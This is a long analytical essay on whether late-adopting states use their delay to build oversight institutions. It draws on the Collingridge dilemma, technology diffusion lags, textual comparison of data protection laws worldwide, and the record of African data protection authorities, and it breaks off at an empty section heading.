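# Do technology follower nations use their delay to build safety institutions?

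## The claim that late adopters gain time to deliberate

The late-adopter advantage is the idea, common in development economics and technology policy, that a state can gain by adopting a technology after others have. Applied to safety, the claim is that a late adopter can watch what the technology does elsewhere, see which rules worked and which failed, and build better oversight before the technology becomes established at home. Most states adopt most technologies late, so most of the world could benefit if the claim is true.

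A follower state adopts a technology after the leaders, who did most of the work of developing it. A leader state develops the technology first or writes the first influential rules for it. Different places can fill these two roles, as in AI, where American companies dominate development but the European Union passed the first broad law. The labels apply to one technology at a time, since a country can follow in software and lead in seeds. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's wide use in leader states and its wide use in a follower. The institutional lag is the time from when a leader founds an oversight body to when a follower does, or from when a follower passes its own law to when it has a working regulator to enforce it.

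### From factories to regulators

The idea began as a claim about industrial development. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a backward country's development can differ from an advanced country's "by the very virtue of its backwardness". In *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, the economist Justin Yifu Lin (2016) summarizes the advantage: a latecomer can borrow from a large backlog of existing inventions, and it can install the latest version of a technology without resistance from users of the old one.

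Both parts of the argument apply fairly well to oversight. The backlog that a late adopter can draw on consists of earlier adopters' statutes, court rulings, accident reports and enforcement records. Besides having no users of old machinery, a late adopter also lacks an industry that grew up around weak rules and lobbies to keep them. Gerschenkron did not make this claim about safety. He did argue that more backward countries relied more on special institutions, often coercive ones, to raise capital and direct entrepreneurs, but those institutions were meant to promote industry, not restrain it.

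The economic record is also much worse than the theory predicts. Every late adopter could borrow from the backlog of existing technology, but most did badly. Lin lists 28 economies whose income per head rose by more than ten percentage points relative to the American level between 1950 and 2008. South Korea's rose from 9% of that level to 63%. Fifteen others, including Argentina, fell by at least ten points, and more than 80% of countries stayed at or below half the American level throughout the period. Lin writes of a "disadvantage of backwardness", which he attributes partly to imitation. In his account, many poor countries built the heavy, capital-intensive industries they saw in rich ones, grew fast for a while, and then fell into stagnation and repeated crises.

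### Who makes the claim about AI

The Brookings Institution commentary *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) applies the argument to AI law. It says timing is "somehow on Latin America's side" because the region has neither legacy computer systems nor entrenched regulation and can leapfrog to rules that fit its own constraints. It also acknowledges that many countries in the region lack the expertise and resources to audit an AI system or enforce a rule. These points are in tension because a state without an old regulatory regime usually lacks experienced inspectors too.

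The fullest version of this claim appears in *Constraint to Capability* (Rosén, Adams and Abdella, 2025), published in December 2025 by SAS, an American company that sells data and AI software, and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation. Rosén, Adams and Abdella describe a "second-mover advantage" for the Global South, the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They argue that these countries, free of the "regulatory debt" of early movers, can design flexible rules and build in local languages, citizen participation and environmental checks from the start. SAS later used a stronger phrase in the title of its press release, *New report reveals how emerging markets could hold ‘structural advantage’*.

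SAS sells AI tools, so it has a commercial reason to tell governments that a late start is an asset and that they should act now. The lead author works for the company, the text ends with a link to its technology, and SAS edited the version it published, according to a note at the end. The argument may still be right, but the evidence is thin. The examples of good governance are mostly strategies, draft bills and voluntary guides, and few have results to examine. One of the more concrete examples, a scheme in which companies stress-test AI systems under supervision, comes from Singapore. Singapore had the world's second-highest rate of AI use in late 2025, so it is a poor illustration of the benefits of adopting late.

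Officials in follower states describe the advantage differently. Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein is AI lead for the digital strategy of the Cayman Islands, a territory of 89,000 people with no dedicated AI regulator. She writes in *When the framework doesn't fit* that the advantage is speed, because all the relevant people can meet in one room and a pilot can run and change within months. She has also watched the European Union struggle with its own law, and concludes that her government should equip its existing financial regulator and ombudsman to handle AI instead of founding a new body. She is reasoning from another jurisdiction's results, though this is a small case. Her proposal is still a plan and has no record yet.

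Other advisers to the same governments see little benefit in delay. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) warns that inaction is not neutral, because risks grow and inequalities become entrenched in the meantime. It adds that governments cannot simply copy AI rules from another jurisdiction.

### Knowledge without entrenchment

The best theoretical case for the claim comes from a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could still change it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, factories, habits, jobs and other technologies depend on the technology as it is, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge's book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Engineers and policy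 scholars call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, and they call the dependence entrenchment.

Collingridge was describing one society over time. The dilemma is weaker when two societies are at different stages, because knowledge of harms crosses borders easily, while the roads, seed stocks and office routines built around a technology stay where they are. A follower might therefore learn of the harms while it can still easily change how it uses the technology.

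Late adopters might gain time to deliberate, with two reservations. First, a state that imports finished software gets a design the supplier has already settled for its home market, and it controls only whether and how its people use it. Second, some lessons from earlier adopters do not apply elsewhere. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. People can learn little about a chatbot's failures in Yoruba from its failures in English, and a field trial in Iowa cannot establish what a crop will do among its wild relatives in Mexico.

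### The deliberation window

The claim becomes testable once it has dates. The deliberation window is the date of entrenchment at home minus the date when evidence from leader states is available. If both countries' clocks start when the technology reaches wide use in leader states, then

window = adoption lag + years from wide use to entrenchment at home − years leaders need to produce usable evidence.

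The following numbers are invented, to show how the sum behaves.

| | Slow technology | Fast technology |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use in leader states | 1990 | 2023 |
| Usable evidence from leaders | 2002 (12 years later) | 2028 (5 years later) |
| Wide use in the follower state | 2010 (a lag of 20 years) | 2024 (a lag of 1 year) |
| Entrenchment in the follower state | 2018 (8 years after wide use) | 2027 (3 years after wide use) |
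| Deliberation window | 16 years | minus 1 year |

With the slow technology, the follower has sixteen years when it knows what happened abroad and can still choose. The leader had no such period. If entrenchment also took eight years there, the leader was locked in by 1998, four years before the evidence arrived, which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. The time the follower gains over the leader equals the twenty-year adoption lag, so each year cut from the lag shortens the follower's window by a year.

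With the fast technology, the follower gains only one year and is locked in before the evidence exists. A lag of two years would bring the window to zero. Institutions also take time to build. If a law, a budget and a trained staff take six years, the slow case still leaves ten years for study. In the fast case, the state would have had to start in 2021, two years before anyone was using the technology widely.

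Governments have some power over these quantities. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge proposed several remedies that his readers tend to neglect, including keeping options open and managing entrenchment. A state can delay entrenchment by pausing approvals, licensing a product for a trial period, or signing contracts that it can leave. It can also run its own tests instead of waiting for a foreign record. The window measures only the time available, so a sixteen-year window is the same length whether the state studies foreign experience or neither studies nor builds anything.

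### How long the lags are

Economists have measured how late technologies arrive, and the lags have shortened greatly. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 47 years after invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found a mean lag of 41 years, but it varied widely by technology, from 49 years for electricity to 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation mobile networks.

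In developing economies, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival falls by an estimated 1.2% for each year later the technology was invented. At that rate, a technology invented 57 years after another arrives with about half the lag. For technologies invented after 1990, the estimated fall is about 5.4% a year, which halves the lag roughly every 13 years, but this estimate is based on three generations of mobile network and may not hold for other technologies. Some recent technologies were still slow to arrive. Solar power took an average of 56 years and electric cars took 37.

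These figures would overstate a follower's delay in the formula above, because they run from the date of invention rather than from wide use in leader states, which comes later. One comparison in the paper does match the formula's definition of lag. Vietnam reached the United States' 1980 level of personal computers per head in 1994, a lag of 14 years. The figures also err in the other direction, because they measure a technology's arrival rather than its entrenchment. Developing economies use the technologies they have adopted at only about 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, and this shallow use probably leaves a state freer to change course for a while. Mobile networks are again the exception, with fourth-generation networks at 135%.

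Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, has spread at the fast end of this range. It reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) reports that 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South were using it in the first half of 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, the shares had risen to 27.5% and 15.4%, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), so the gap is widening even as use grows on both sides. The South trails the North by roughly half a year to three and a half years. The lower bound holds because the South's share in early 2026 was still below the North's in the first half of 2025, and the upper bound because the public had almost no generative AI to adopt before ChatGPT.

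Averages for the South hide some followers that do not lag at all. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United Arab Emirates had the highest adoption rate in the world, at 70.1%. The United States, where most of the leading models come from, ranked 21st at 31.3%, below Hungary at 32.2%. The news site IT-Online reported that South Africa had reached 23.1%. A state like the Emirates depends on technology from elsewhere but has no adoption lag, so it gains no time to deliberate.

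Microsoft sells AI products, and the numbers come from its own data. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses anonymised records from Microsoft's systems and adjusts for differences in device access and mobile use across 147 economies. The measure counts people who used a generative AI product during the period. Someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as a hospital that depends on one, so the figures show where AI has arrived much better than how heavily people and institutions rely on it.

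The remaining term in the formula is the time it takes to gather evidence, which is long for AI rules. Deasey-Weinstein recounts that in May 2026 the European Parliament and Council provisionally agreed to postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Many member states had missed the deadline for appointing authorities. A follower will therefore have to wait until at least 2029, and probably longer, to learn whether those obligations reduce harm. It can learn about the technology's harms sooner, and it can already see that the European model is hard to staff.

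### How rules travel between states

A follower nation may create an oversight body without having used the delay to deliberate. Political scientists who study how policies spread usually distinguish four mechanisms. Learning means choosing a rule or institution after examining its results elsewhere. Emulation means adopting it because others have it, for the sake of standing or from a sense that modern states do such things, without waiting for results. Competition means adopting it to avoid losing investment or trade to a rival that has it. Conditionality means adopting it because market access, aid or a trade agreement depends on doing so.

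Only learning requires time to deliberate. Governments can emulate others at once, as several did when they founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, within about a year of Britain's. They can even adopt rules before the technology arrives. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, observe that AI governance arrangements have multiplied faster than the technology has spread. They describe many governments as making "constrained choices" under technological dependence, scarce capital and weak institutions. These governments face pressure from European market rules and from American cloud and chip companies, and small island states often rely on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations.

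Companies can distort any of the four mechanisms. Vendor shaping is the influence that sellers of a technology have on the design or operation of its oversight. The Tony Blair Institute describes an example from India, where the information technology ministry told companies to seek government approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after the industry objected. It is hard to tell from outside whether the ministry gave in to pressure or corrected a bad rule. The same difficulty arises throughout the subject. For example, researchers comparing data protection statutes have found laws with near-identical wording, which shows that text was copied but not whether the borrower examined it first.

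When borrowing goes wrong, it typically produces an agency that looks right but does not function. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this isomorphic mimicry, a term they take partly from biology, where a harmless snake gains protection by looking like a venomous one. A state can gain in a similar way by passing the model law, naming a commissioner and opening a website, because donors, investors and foreign governments respond to what they can see. Whether the agency inspects anyone is harder to see, so the pressure to make it function is weak. The three scholars also warn of premature load-bearing, in which a new organisation receives the full duties of a mature one and cannot carry them out. A regulator with nine staff and the legal mandate of a European authority would be an example.

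### Five questions for each case

To tell a used window from a wasted one takes evidence of several kinds, and five questions draw it out.

1. How long was the lag? Both the adoption lag and the institutional lag matter, because a state can adopt a technology quickly and regulate it slowly.

2. Did the state study results elsewhere? Commissioned reviews, visits to foreign regulators, hearings that cite foreign enforcement, or a draft that changed after a failure abroad all count. A foreign statute in the footnotes does not, since an emulator would cite it too.

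3. What did the state design differently, and why? A departure from the leader's rule is better evidence of learning if it answers a known fault in that rule. Some departures only reflect what a domestic ministry or industry wanted.

4. Does the body work? The signs are staff, a budget that arrives, and decisions: fines, refusals, approvals with reasons, published tests. A body that has existed for five years and decided nothing has the form without the function.

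5. Who drafted the rules, paid for the body or supplied its tools? Donors and vendors often do some of each. Their help may be what makes an institution possible, and it may also decide what the institution never looks at.

Good answers to all five questions would still not prove that delay led to better institutions. A state with decades of experience in regulating medicines or farm exports may build a good AI or biotechnology regulator whenever it starts. The useful comparisons are between states with similar lags and different experience, or similar experience and different lags.

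On the third question, copying a foreign law can be a better use of delay than designing an original one. A new design has no case law, guidance or trained staff anywhere in the world to draw on, and companies must learn it from scratch for what may be a small market. A copied rule comes with precedents, may open trade with the state that wrote it, and lets local regulators consult people who have already applied it. Borrowing was half of the advantage that Gerschenkron saw in arriving late. A state that examines five foreign laws and copies the best one nearly word for word has learned from them, and if it funds the inspectors, it may get a better regulator than a neighbour with a cleverly designed law but no staff to enforce it.

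## Data protection laws in 172 countries: copied or learned

Data protection laws govern how companies and public bodies collect, use and share information about people. They are a good test of the late-adopter claim because most countries now have such a law, and the most recent adopters had decades of foreign experience to study.

Sweden enacted the first national data privacy law in 1973. The Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf counted 172 countries with such laws by March 2025 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted one since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Counts vary with the definition, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a professional association's figure of 144 countries with comprehensive laws in January 2025.

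Few countries still lack a data protection law, so much of the activity has moved to revising existing ones. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) counted 12 more countries with laws in 2023 and 2024 and concluded, for the first time in nine biennial reviews, that revisions now matter more than new laws. Revising a law gives a state a second chance to learn from other countries' results, and it can now learn from its own as well.

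### The European template and its reward

Most of these laws derive from three European texts. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty called Convention 108 in 1981. The EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995, then replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under all three, one general law covers both companies and government, organisations need a lawful reason to use personal data and must keep to a stated purpose, and people can see and correct the data held about them. The Directive and the GDPR also require an independent authority to enforce the rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a 2018 finding by Greenleaf that all 126 privacy laws then in the world shared ten core elements of Convention 108.

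The American law professor Paul Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, attributes part of this success to convenience. A government can translate and adapt a single European text, whereas American privacy law is spread over separate statutes for areas such as credit reports, video rentals and banks. The EU designed its law to harmonise its own members' rules, not for export. Some members had already legislated in the 1970s.

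The EU also gives other countries an incentive to pass similar laws, because personal data can flow freely out of the EU only to a country whose protection the European Commission has judged "adequate". Before 1995 many member states had demanded "equivalent" protection abroad, and the Directive adopted the weaker "adequate" as a compromise. Today the Commission proposes a decision, then adopts it after a board of national regulators has given an opinion and representatives of the member states have approved the decision. The Commission must consider the country's rule of law and enforcement as well as the text of its statute. Companies in countries without an adequacy decision can still receive European data, but they need approved contract clauses or binding internal rules.

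Adequacy therefore gives states a reason to follow Europe whether or not its rules work, which makes it a form of conditionality. Few states have received an adequacy decision. Brazil got one in January 2026, joining 16 others, according to Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, and the list includes places as small as Jersey and the Faroe Islands. Kenya concluded negotiations in November 2026, Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) reported, and would be the first African country on the list. Well over a hundred countries outside the EU have passed data protection laws without getting a decision, although some surely hoped for one.

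The test has also become harder over time. The Commission approved Argentina in 2003 in a four-page decision. Japan needed two years of talks and a set of extra rules to qualify in 2019. Waiting has been a disadvantage here, because Argentina, the earlier adopter, got the same approval with less work.

### Measuring how alike the laws are

Countries can follow a shared template for data protection law in their own words or copy another country's statute outright. *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024) compares the wording of these laws and concludes that they are growing more alike and that near-copies are more common than ever. Regional families of laws are more typical than direct copies of the EU's texts. The paper also concludes that emulation, rather than learning, drives many new adoptions.

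They used two standard measures of distance between texts. Both give 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common. The Jaccard distance looks only at which terms occur:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (terms found in both texts ÷ terms found in either text)

The cosine distance also takes account of how often each term occurs. It treats the counts for each text as a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction, and compares the two directions:

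cosine distance = 1 − (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The invented clauses "The controller shall protect the data" and "The controller must protect the data" share four of their six distinct words, so the Jaccard distance between them is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. Cosine distance uses word counts, which in each clause are two for "the" and one for every other word. Multiplying the counts for each shared word and adding the results gives 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. Each clause's vector of counts has length √8, so the cosine distance is 1 − 7/8, or 0.125. This is lower than the Jaccard distance partly because "the", which both clauses repeat, carries extra weight. McNicholas and Crum used n-grams, which are short sequences of words or characters, but the arithmetic is the same.

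Real statutes are long, and even a known copy scores well above zero, so McNicholas and Crum measured pairs of texts whose relationship historians already know.

| Pair of texts | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and Britain's of 1948 (known copying) | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 (known influence) | 0.632 | 0.162 |
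| **Average pair of data protection laws** | **0.752** | **0.386** |
| American Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 (known influence) | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| American and German tax rules for charities (unrelated) | 0.926 | 0.795 |

The average pair of data protection laws is thus about as similar as the first American copyright act and its British model, and much less similar than the two Companies Acts. Some of the similarity comes from the subject, since any two laws on personal data will use words like "consent" and "processing".

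They then compare data protection laws with gaming compacts, which are agreements between American states and Native American tribes about casinos, and with bills of rights from places with a shared legal origin.

| | Data protection laws | Gaming compacts | Bills of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard distance | 0.752 | 0.824 | 0.840 |
| Average cosine distance | 0.386 | 0.422 | 0.604 |
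| Near-copies, Jaccard below 0.69 | 14.06% of pairs | 12.6% | 0% |
| Near-copies, cosine below 0.2 | 1.39% of pairs | 7.4% | 0% |
| Average years between the two texts in the four most similar pairs (Jaccard / cosine) | 3.5 / 3.5 | 8.5 / 8.75 | 38.5 / 28 |

They also found that pauses in adoption took up 13.5% of the period for data protection laws, compared with 75.7% for gaming compacts and 52.0% for hospitals' patient-classification systems.

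The case for emulation rests on timing. McNicholas and Crum follow the usual definitions, under which legislators are learning, rather than emulating, if they wait to observe the outcomes of foreign laws. If legislators were waiting, we should see long intervals between a law and its copy, and periods when hardly any country legislates because all are watching for results. Data protection laws have instead spread at short intervals with few pauses.

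### What the timing can prove

This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the two measures of near-copying give results that differ by a factor of ten. The Jaccard cut-off of 0.69 is looser than the scores for India's Companies Act and even Singapore's governance code, so it probably includes laws that are merely related. Under the stricter cosine cut-off, data protection laws show far less copying than gaming compacts.

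The share of pairs that are near-copies is also a poor guide to how many laws were copied. McNicholas and Crum used 148 data protection laws in their study of pauses. If the text comparison used the same 148, it covered 10,878 pairs. If each law after the first closely copied only the one before it, 147 pairs would be near-copies, or 1.35%. If instead 18 laws were near-identical and the other 130 were original, 153 pairs would be near-copies, or 1.41%. The reported 1.39% could therefore mean that almost every country copied or that few did.

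The figure of 3.5 years comes from only four pairs. It also measures the age of the borrower's closest model, and the borrower may have had a much longer record to study. A country that copied its neighbour's 2018 law in 2021 could still have examined more than twenty years of results under the 1995 Directive.

A lack of pauses also doesn't show that individual countries acted in haste. If countries adopted laws at random times, at an average rate of 3.3 a year, a year with no new law would occur only about once in 27 years, even if every country had spent a decade on research first. The 1,169 gaming compacts did have long pauses between them, but a state can sign compacts with many tribes at once, which bunches them together.

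The individual clauses are more informative. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda both allow the use of personal data "to administer justice", a ground that the GDPR does not list separately. Their lists also share five other grounds, which looks like regional borrowing. In southern Africa, Zambia requires companies to assess the risks of some kinds of data processing beforehand, while Zimbabwe dropped that requirement and accepts implied consent. Zimbabwe's legislators clearly changed the template, but it is unclear whether they had studied how risk assessments worked elsewhere.

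McNicholas and Crum presented this work in a slide deck and do not seem to have published a fuller paper. Their claim that laws resemble each other by region is plausible, but the one about motives needs other evidence.

### A parallel test

Freedom-of-information laws, which let people request government records, have spread in a similar way. Daniel Berliner's *Follow your Neighbor?* (2013) scored these laws on 61 design features and compared 4,096 pairs of countries in which one had legislated before the other. On average, 43.6% of the features matched. The share was 4.4 percentage points higher for countries in the same region, after allowing for the characteristics of the country that legislated later, and 6.3 points higher when the two capitals were within 500 kilometres of each other.

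Berliner also tested the rival explanations. Countries that competed for the same export markets did not have more similar laws. Countries that received foreign aid had laws slightly less like their donors', the opposite of what conditionality would predict. He found only a weak sign that legislators favoured models from countries that had reduced corruption.

This supports the regional pattern in data protection, with some limits. The 4.4-point gap amounts to fewer than three of the 61 features, though Berliner considers it large given how little the scores vary. He had no data on how well each law worked, so he could not test whether countries copied the successful ones. He also defines emulation more broadly than McNicholas and Crum do. His definition includes something close to learning, "active lesson-drawing", in which officials look for a foreign rule that has solved a similar problem.

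His examples show how differently countries can borrow. Angola's 2002 law follows Portugal's 1993 law down to the order of particular articles. Nigerian legislators toured the United States and Britain after receiving a bill in 2000, yet Nigeria did not pass a law until 2011. Mexican officials visited four countries before their 2002 law, which then became the regional model, and Ecuador hired Mexican consultants to help write its own. A text comparison would mark Ecuador as an imitator of Mexico, but it would not show that copying also gave Ecuador some of the research Mexico had already done.

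### Study and bargaining in Asia

Case studies give more direct evidence of what governments looked at and wanted. *The EU's Digital Footprint* (Zhang, 2025) traces when Japan and Singapore adopted provisions found in European law. Japan adopted 3 by 2005, another 12 by 2016 and 2 more by 2022. Zhang finds learning mainly in the early period, when the officials drafting Japan's 2003 privacy act referred explicitly to Convention 108 and the 1995 Directive. Such references alone are weak evidence of learning.

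For the busiest period, from 2005 to 2016, Zhang gives more weight to socialisation, the gradual absorption of norms through regular contact. Masao Horibe, for example, served on the international expert group that drafted privacy guidelines in 1980, helped write Japan's act, and later chaired its regulator.

Schwartz describes the next stage as a negotiation. In 2014 Greenleaf had called Japanese data protection an illusion, citing easily manipulated exceptions and a lack of evidence of enforcement. Japan strengthened its act in 2015 and opened talks with the EU in 2017. In January 2019 the two recognised each other's laws, six months after signing a trade agreement. Schwartz argues that Japan chose the European system partly on its merits, and that the EU was more flexible than its reputation suggests.

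The details of the deal suggest that Japan was motivated more by market access. It agreed to give extra protection to information about trade-union membership and sexual orientation, but only in data from the EU. If the government had concluded from European experience that this protection was worth having, it would have had good reason to extend it to data about its own residents.

Singapore took longer to pass a law and copied less. Its Academy of Law published a working paper on data protection in the early 1990s, and the government reviewed foreign laws before choosing a voluntary code for companies. In 2002 an official committee noticed that an earlier code did not account for the EU's limits on data transfers, which could put Singapore's businesses at a disadvantage. Hong Kong, a close competitor, had passed a law in 1996. Singapore passed its own in 2012 and set up a regulator the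 next year. Zhang counts four new European provisions in the first period, three in the second and two in the third, and identifies competition as the main motive.

Singapore used its delay to study, and it adopted a more flexible law than the European one. But its officials mostly examined effects on trade, and a state can study what a rule does for business carefully without learning much about whether it protects anyone.

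Elsewhere in the region, Corning (2024) argues in *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia*, governments learned from growing threats to data security that they needed better rules, and they took much of the text from the GDPR. Thailand's law, for example, includes the GDPR's right to move one's data between services and its duty to report breaches, as CNIL's *The European model* notes. These governments were learning about their own problem, but this doesn't show whether they also checked how well the European solution worked.

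The EU has been a follower too. Schwartz traces the GDPR's duty to report data breaches to a 2002 California statute and its rules on children's data to a 1998 American law. He traces its principle of building privacy into products from the start to Ontario. The California statute was 14 years old when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, so European lawmakers had plenty of time to learn from it. Schwartz documents the borrowing, but not what evidence they considered.

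Companies could also have spread the rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set standards abroad through its market. In her account, exporters adopt EU rules worldwide to save costs, then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic rivals. Schwartz found that neither Japan nor the United States followed that sequence. The evidence on companies is mixed. *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages and found that most American online services gave Europeans better protection than Americans. But Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that 75% of 177 firms used identical wording for both groups, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*.

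### Whether the template fits poorer states

Critics argue that much of the world has copied a law made for rich countries. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) presents the spread of GDPR-style rules as a kind of regulatory imperialism that burdens poorer economies with compliance costs and holds back innovation. ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, points out that the EU was open about wanting to set the global standard. Věra Jourová, then the responsible commissioner, said so when the GDPR came into effect.

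The strongest part of this case is about capacity. A GDPR-style law depends on a regulator with lawyers and technical staff, and on companies that can afford to document what they do with data. A state that copies the whole text gives its new regulator every duty at once, which risks premature load-bearing, or overloading an institution before it can cope.

Defenders reply that countries adapt the model. Elizabeth Denham, a former British information commissioner, told Canadian legislators that many African and South American countries take inspiration from the GDPR without "copying and pasting" it, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. She was speaking from personal experience, but Zimbabwe's omissions and Singapore's lighter law are consistent with her account. The charge of imperialism is also hard to reconcile with the local demand that Corning describes and with the many countries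 that passed laws without receiving an adequacy decision.

The critics' argument about the burden of these laws is stronger than their argument about coercion. But the burden depends on enforcement, and in many of the states that worry the critics most, the data protection authority is weak or does not yet exist. A law that nobody enforces costs companies little, though it also does little to protect people.

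## African data protection authorities: the gap between law and regulator

Only four African countries had a data protection law in 2007, according to Hunter and Dimba's *The changing story of data protection in Africa*. By April 2026, 44 countries had one and 37 had a working authority to enforce it, leaving seven with a law but no working regulator. The 2026 figures come from *Data Governance Across Africa*, a dashboard kept by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

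Other counts differ slightly, partly because "working" is a loose term. A 2025 industry count, summarised in TechTrendsKE's *39 African Nations Enact Data Laws, 34 Form Regulators*, listed the Republic of Congo as having set up an authority, but the country did not inaugurate its commission until early 2026, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)*.

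### Years between law and regulator

Many countries that now have a regulator waited years for it. Cape Verde passed Africa's first data protection law in 2001 but appointed no commissioners until 2015, according to *Data Protection Authorities in Africa* (Babalola and Sesan, 2021). Angola passed its law in 2011, created an authority by presidential decree in 2016, and swore in the authority's board in October 2019. Algeria's 2018 law could take effect only once its authority existed. Three years later the government had still not formed one, so Algerians had no enforceable rights under the law.

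Other countries moved quickly. Burkina Faso opened the continent's first authority in 2007, three years after passing its law, and Senegal passed its law and founded its authority in the same year. The table lists some of these dates and what each authority has done since. It draws on King'ori and Dorwart's *A Look into DPA Strategies in the African Continent* (2022), as well as on Babalola and Sesan and Tech Hive Advisory.

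| Country | Law | Authority at work | Gap in years | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Verde | 2001 | 2015 | 14 | 1,307 authorisations and no published fines by 2022 |
| Tunisia | 2004 | 2008 | 4 | 117 fines in 2020 |
| Senegal | 2008 | 2008 | 0 | 27 authorisations in one recent quarter |
| Angola | 2011 | 2019 | 8 | Fines of $505,000 and $112,000 in 2026 |
| Kenya | 2019 | by 2021 | 2 or less | More than 110 decisions in 2025 |
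| Zambia | 2021 | 2025 | 4 | Began registering organisations in 2025 |

Angola's authority is now active. It fined a technology company and a digital centre in the period covered by Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)*. Egypt is at an earlier stage. It passed its law in 2020 and still had no authority in 2022, but by early 2026 its Personal Data Protection Centre was publishing guidelines on consent, licences and record-keeping, and a form for reporting data breaches. The Comoros passed its law in 2021, but the government had still not formed the authority by mid-2025, according to Tech Hive Advisory's update for May and June 2025.

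King'ori and Dorwart attribute such delays to political and procedural obstacles and to a lack of money and expertise. None of these causes involves studying how other regulators work, so the delays look like drift, in which a state lets time pass without building an institution or preparing to build one.

An authority can also study older regulators after it opens. In early 2026 a delegation from Mauritania's authority visited Senegal's to learn how it handles complaints and runs inspections. Senegal's regulator had 18 years of experience by then, and its working conditions are probably closer to Mauritania's than those of a regulator in Paris.

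A government can also abolish its data protection authority. In 2026 Niger's government approved a decree dissolving the country's authority and giving its work to the justice and interior ministries. Ministries hold a great deal of personal data, so the government will now supervise its own use of it.

### What the laws allow

Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025), in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*, compared the 20 African laws they could obtain in English in March 2024. Three researchers read every law separately and recorded which powers it contained. They agreed poorly at first, scoring 0.35 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. After they discussed their differences and decided to count only explicit provisions, the score rose to 0.77.

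| Provision | Laws, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A data protection authority | 20 |
| Coverage of both government and companies | 20 |
| Financial penalties | 20 |
| Criminal penalties | 20 |
| Organisations must register with or notify the authority | 20 |
| The authority can impose sanctions itself | 17 |
| Individuals can sue for compensation | 13 |
| Coverage of organisations abroad | 11 |
| Compliance audits | 10 |

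Most of this follows the European template, but the registration duty comes from an old version of it. The EU's 1995 Directive required organisations to notify regulators when they processed personal data. The GDPR dropped that general duty because, according to its preamble, notification had created costs without always improving protection. All 20 African laws contain some form of the duty, including several passed after the GDPR. A government that had examined the European results would have had good reason to leave the duty out.

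An authority might also have had a reason to keep registration, because it brings in fees. King'ori and Dorwart found that authorities short of public money were looking to fees and penalties for income. Nigeria, Somalia and Malawi, which legislated in 2023 and 2024, require registration only from organisations of major importance. This narrower rule addresses the fault the EU had found, though Raji and colleagues do not establish whether the drafters had that fault in mind.

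The penalties differ more from Europe's. Raji and colleagues treat criminal sanctions as the main difference. Some are severe. In Lesotho and Eswatini, for example, a chief executive can serve the prison sentence imposed on a company. But the contrast with Europe is smaller than they suggest, because the GDPR lets member states add their own criminal penalties. Raji and colleagues found no prosecutions under the 20 laws. Uganda has since obtained its first conviction, of a loan company's director, according to Tech Hive Advisory's update for July and August 2025.

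Kenya changed the European formula for fines in a way that favours large companies. The maximum under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Kenya it is 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower. The maximum is therefore the same, roughly $36,000, for every company with turnover above 500 million shillings (about $3.6 million at 2023 exchange rates). The Kenyan regulator fined the Chinese phone maker Oppo the maximum 5 million shillings in 2022.

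Authorities in Nigeria, Somalia and Malawi have a stronger tool against large companies, because they can order an offender to account for the profit it made from a violation. European regulators can consider such profits when they set a fine, but the GDPR has no separate order of this kind.

### Who controls the money and the leadership

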